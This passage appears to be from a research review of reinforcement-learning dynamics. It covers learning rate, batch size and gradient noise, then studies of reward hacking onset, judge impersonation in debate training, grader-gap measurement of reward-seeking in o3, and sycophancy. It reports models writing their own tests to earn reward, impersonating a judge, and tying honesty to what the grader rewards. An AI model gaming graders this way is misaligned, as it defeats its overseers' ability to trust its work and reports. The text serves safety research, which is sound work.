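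According to the fitted curves, halving the learning rate delayed failure by a factor of about 1.6, which is closer to the factor of 2 predicted by the drift law than to the 4 predicted by the noise law. A statistical test rejected the noise law (p < 0.0001) but not the drift law (p ≈ 0.29). Runs that followed the square-root rule failed after similar numbers of answers, as both laws predict. With each batch split into eight steps, training failed after 56 to 80 steps when batches had 4,096 answers and after 648 steps when they had 512. In both cases, the model had produced roughly 30,000 to 50,000 answers by then.

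The fit is loose, and chance clearly affects individual runs. At one pair of settings, a run with one seed failed after about 33,000 answers, while a run with another seed had not failed after 147,000. Noise could cause such differences even if drift determines the typical time to failure.

The drift law also depends on noise, through σ. Stronger noise shortens the useful part of each Adam step, which delays failure. A noisier Adam run could therefore look safer at a given step just because it has made less progress.

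In these failures, the models got worse at the mathematics problems they were trained on, which had checkable answers, so none of the failures is reward hacking. The results are still useful for designing experiments on hacking, because they show that training on equal numbers of answers doesn't guarantee equal learning. At the highest of the main learning rates, the larger batch needed 2.3 times as many answers as the smaller one to reach 15% accuracy, even though both followed the square-root rule. Comparing hacking after equal numbers of answers would therefore mean comparing a model that had learned more with one that had learned less.

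### When hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how the timing of reward hacking depends on training settings. They collected 325 runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it. The model could write its own version, which the grader would then run, so a program that failed the real tests could still earn full reward. Deng and colleagues defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks.

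Sampling more answers per prompt could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model being more likely to find a rare hack when it writes more answers. If a hack appears in one answer out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1.6% with 16 answers and 6.2% with 64.

The drift law gives a second explanation. At a fixed learning rate, averaging over four times as many answers can as much as double Adam's average movement per step, so the model reaches any given point in fewer steps. But each step uses four times as many answers, so a run that starts hacking in half as many steps has produced twice as many answers by then. Either way, the result counts against sampling noise as the main cause of hacking here, because more answers per prompt reduce that noise.

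The learning rate also shifted the onset of hacking, and the study's prediction errors suggest that a lower rate delayed it. At a rate of 0.00007, using five real runs to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 9% to 45%, depending on the other settings. At 0.00003, the error was exactly zero. For runs that never reached the onset of hacking, Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step instead, so the zero error most likely means that few or none of the runs at the lower rate reached it. If so, lowering the learning rate by a little more than half delayed hacking beyond the end of training. These runs probably also learned less about programming, so the delay alone doesn't make the lower rate a better choice.

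The order of the training problems affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts the onset from a few smaller runs, and used it to choose four orderings. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings of the same problems. Starting with easy problems tended to make hacking begin earlier, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end, when the model had few correct answers to compete with its hacks. Since the order can change the onset even when batch size and learning rate stay the same, a comparison of noise levels would have to use the same order in every run.

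In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as a judge that didn't see the correct answers. The Gemini model learned to persuade the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

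Hacking began sooner when the team trained on a fifth of the problems and kept all other settings the same. Each problem then came up five times as often, but the number of answers per step didn't change, so repetition is a more plausible cause than a change in noise strength. Using the smaller dataset hurt performance on new problems less when the reward came from the judge than when it was based on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge makes similar errors on many problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, text that impersonates the judge would act like the shared wrong answer in the multiplication experiment.

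The main result of the same study is confounded with learning rate. Kenton and colleagues added a second player that criticized each solution before the judge decided, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But training with the critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. In the multiplication experiment, a threefold difference in learning rate was enough to determine whether hacking barely changed or increased greatly. The critic may well account for most of the improvement, since peak accuracy also rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. A run without the critic at the same low learning rate would show how much of the improvement came from the critic.

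A language model used as a judge also adds noise, because it can give different verdicts on the same answer. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts, which cuts the standard deviation of this noise to about a third if the verdicts are independent.

### Reward-seeking over a training run

A model can exploit a flaw out of habit, without considering how its grader works. A *reward-seeking* model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is closer to a value, because it could guide behaviour in new situations.

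To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy does so in 30%, the *grader gap* is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users' preferences has a negative gap.

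They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but couldn't finish its task without it.

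The method worked on a model with a known tendency. After training taught an open 120-billion-parameter model to hack its rewards, the model's average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

These results concern the length of training, not gradient noise. The later versions of o3 had taken more steps, moved further from their starting weights and seen more tasks, all with the settings of a single run. The growth may also not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such growth. The two models differ in their training tasks and probably in how much reinforcement learning they received, so the results don't contradict each other.

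Task variety is another possible cause. *Physics of RL*, a post, uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with task-specific skills. In the model, whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common. With a single task, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it works better from the start or improves faster. With many tasks, it has a further advantage if it transfers between tasks better than task-specific skills do. The rarer it is at first, the more tasks are needed for it to become dominant. This resembles the multiplication experiment, where the answer that worked on every prompt was reinforced by all of them.

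The equations contain no gradient noise, so the predicted effect of variety doesn't depend on it. They also leave out any drawback to learning a skill. One commenter objected that a model that already has a good task-specific skill may gain nothing by also learning to reason about the grader. The post presents its prediction as a hypothesis to test.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. These measurements could help researchers test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

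A test of whether task variety favours reward-seeking would need to control for gradient noise. Different tasks tend to have different gradients, so more varied batches usually have noisier gradients. An experimenter could use larger batches for the varied tasks to keep the noise level the same, but would then also have to match the number of steps and the average movement of the weights.

### Sycophancy

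None of these reinforcement-learning experiments measured whether batch size, learning-rate schedule or optimizer changes sycophancy, but they suggest how it could happen. If human or AI graders tend to reward agreement, then agreeing with the user earns reward on many prompts, much like the shared wrong answer. If graders accept agreement on 80% of prompts and the model earns a reward on 60% of its answers, the simple formula u − V gives a push of +0.2 towards agreement. Once the model earns a reward on 90% of its answers, the push is −0.1. A larger learning rate might let agreement dominate before the push reverses.

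This is only a conjecture, because the formula describes the same answer on every prompt, while agreement is worded differently each time. Sycophancy is also harder to score than multiplication. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell a flattering or plausible argument from a sound one when the question is subjective.

A study would also have to distinguish a tendency to please the user from a tendency to please the grader. Both lead a model to agree with the user when the grader rewards agreement, but they lead to different behaviour when the user and the grader have conflicting preferences. Højmark and colleagues created this conflict for models they had trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model followed the preferences of the authority it had learned to flatter. Running the same test on models trained to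 equal reward with different batch sizes or optimizers, using several seeds for each setting, could show whether these settings change whose preferences a model follows as well as how often it agrees with the user.
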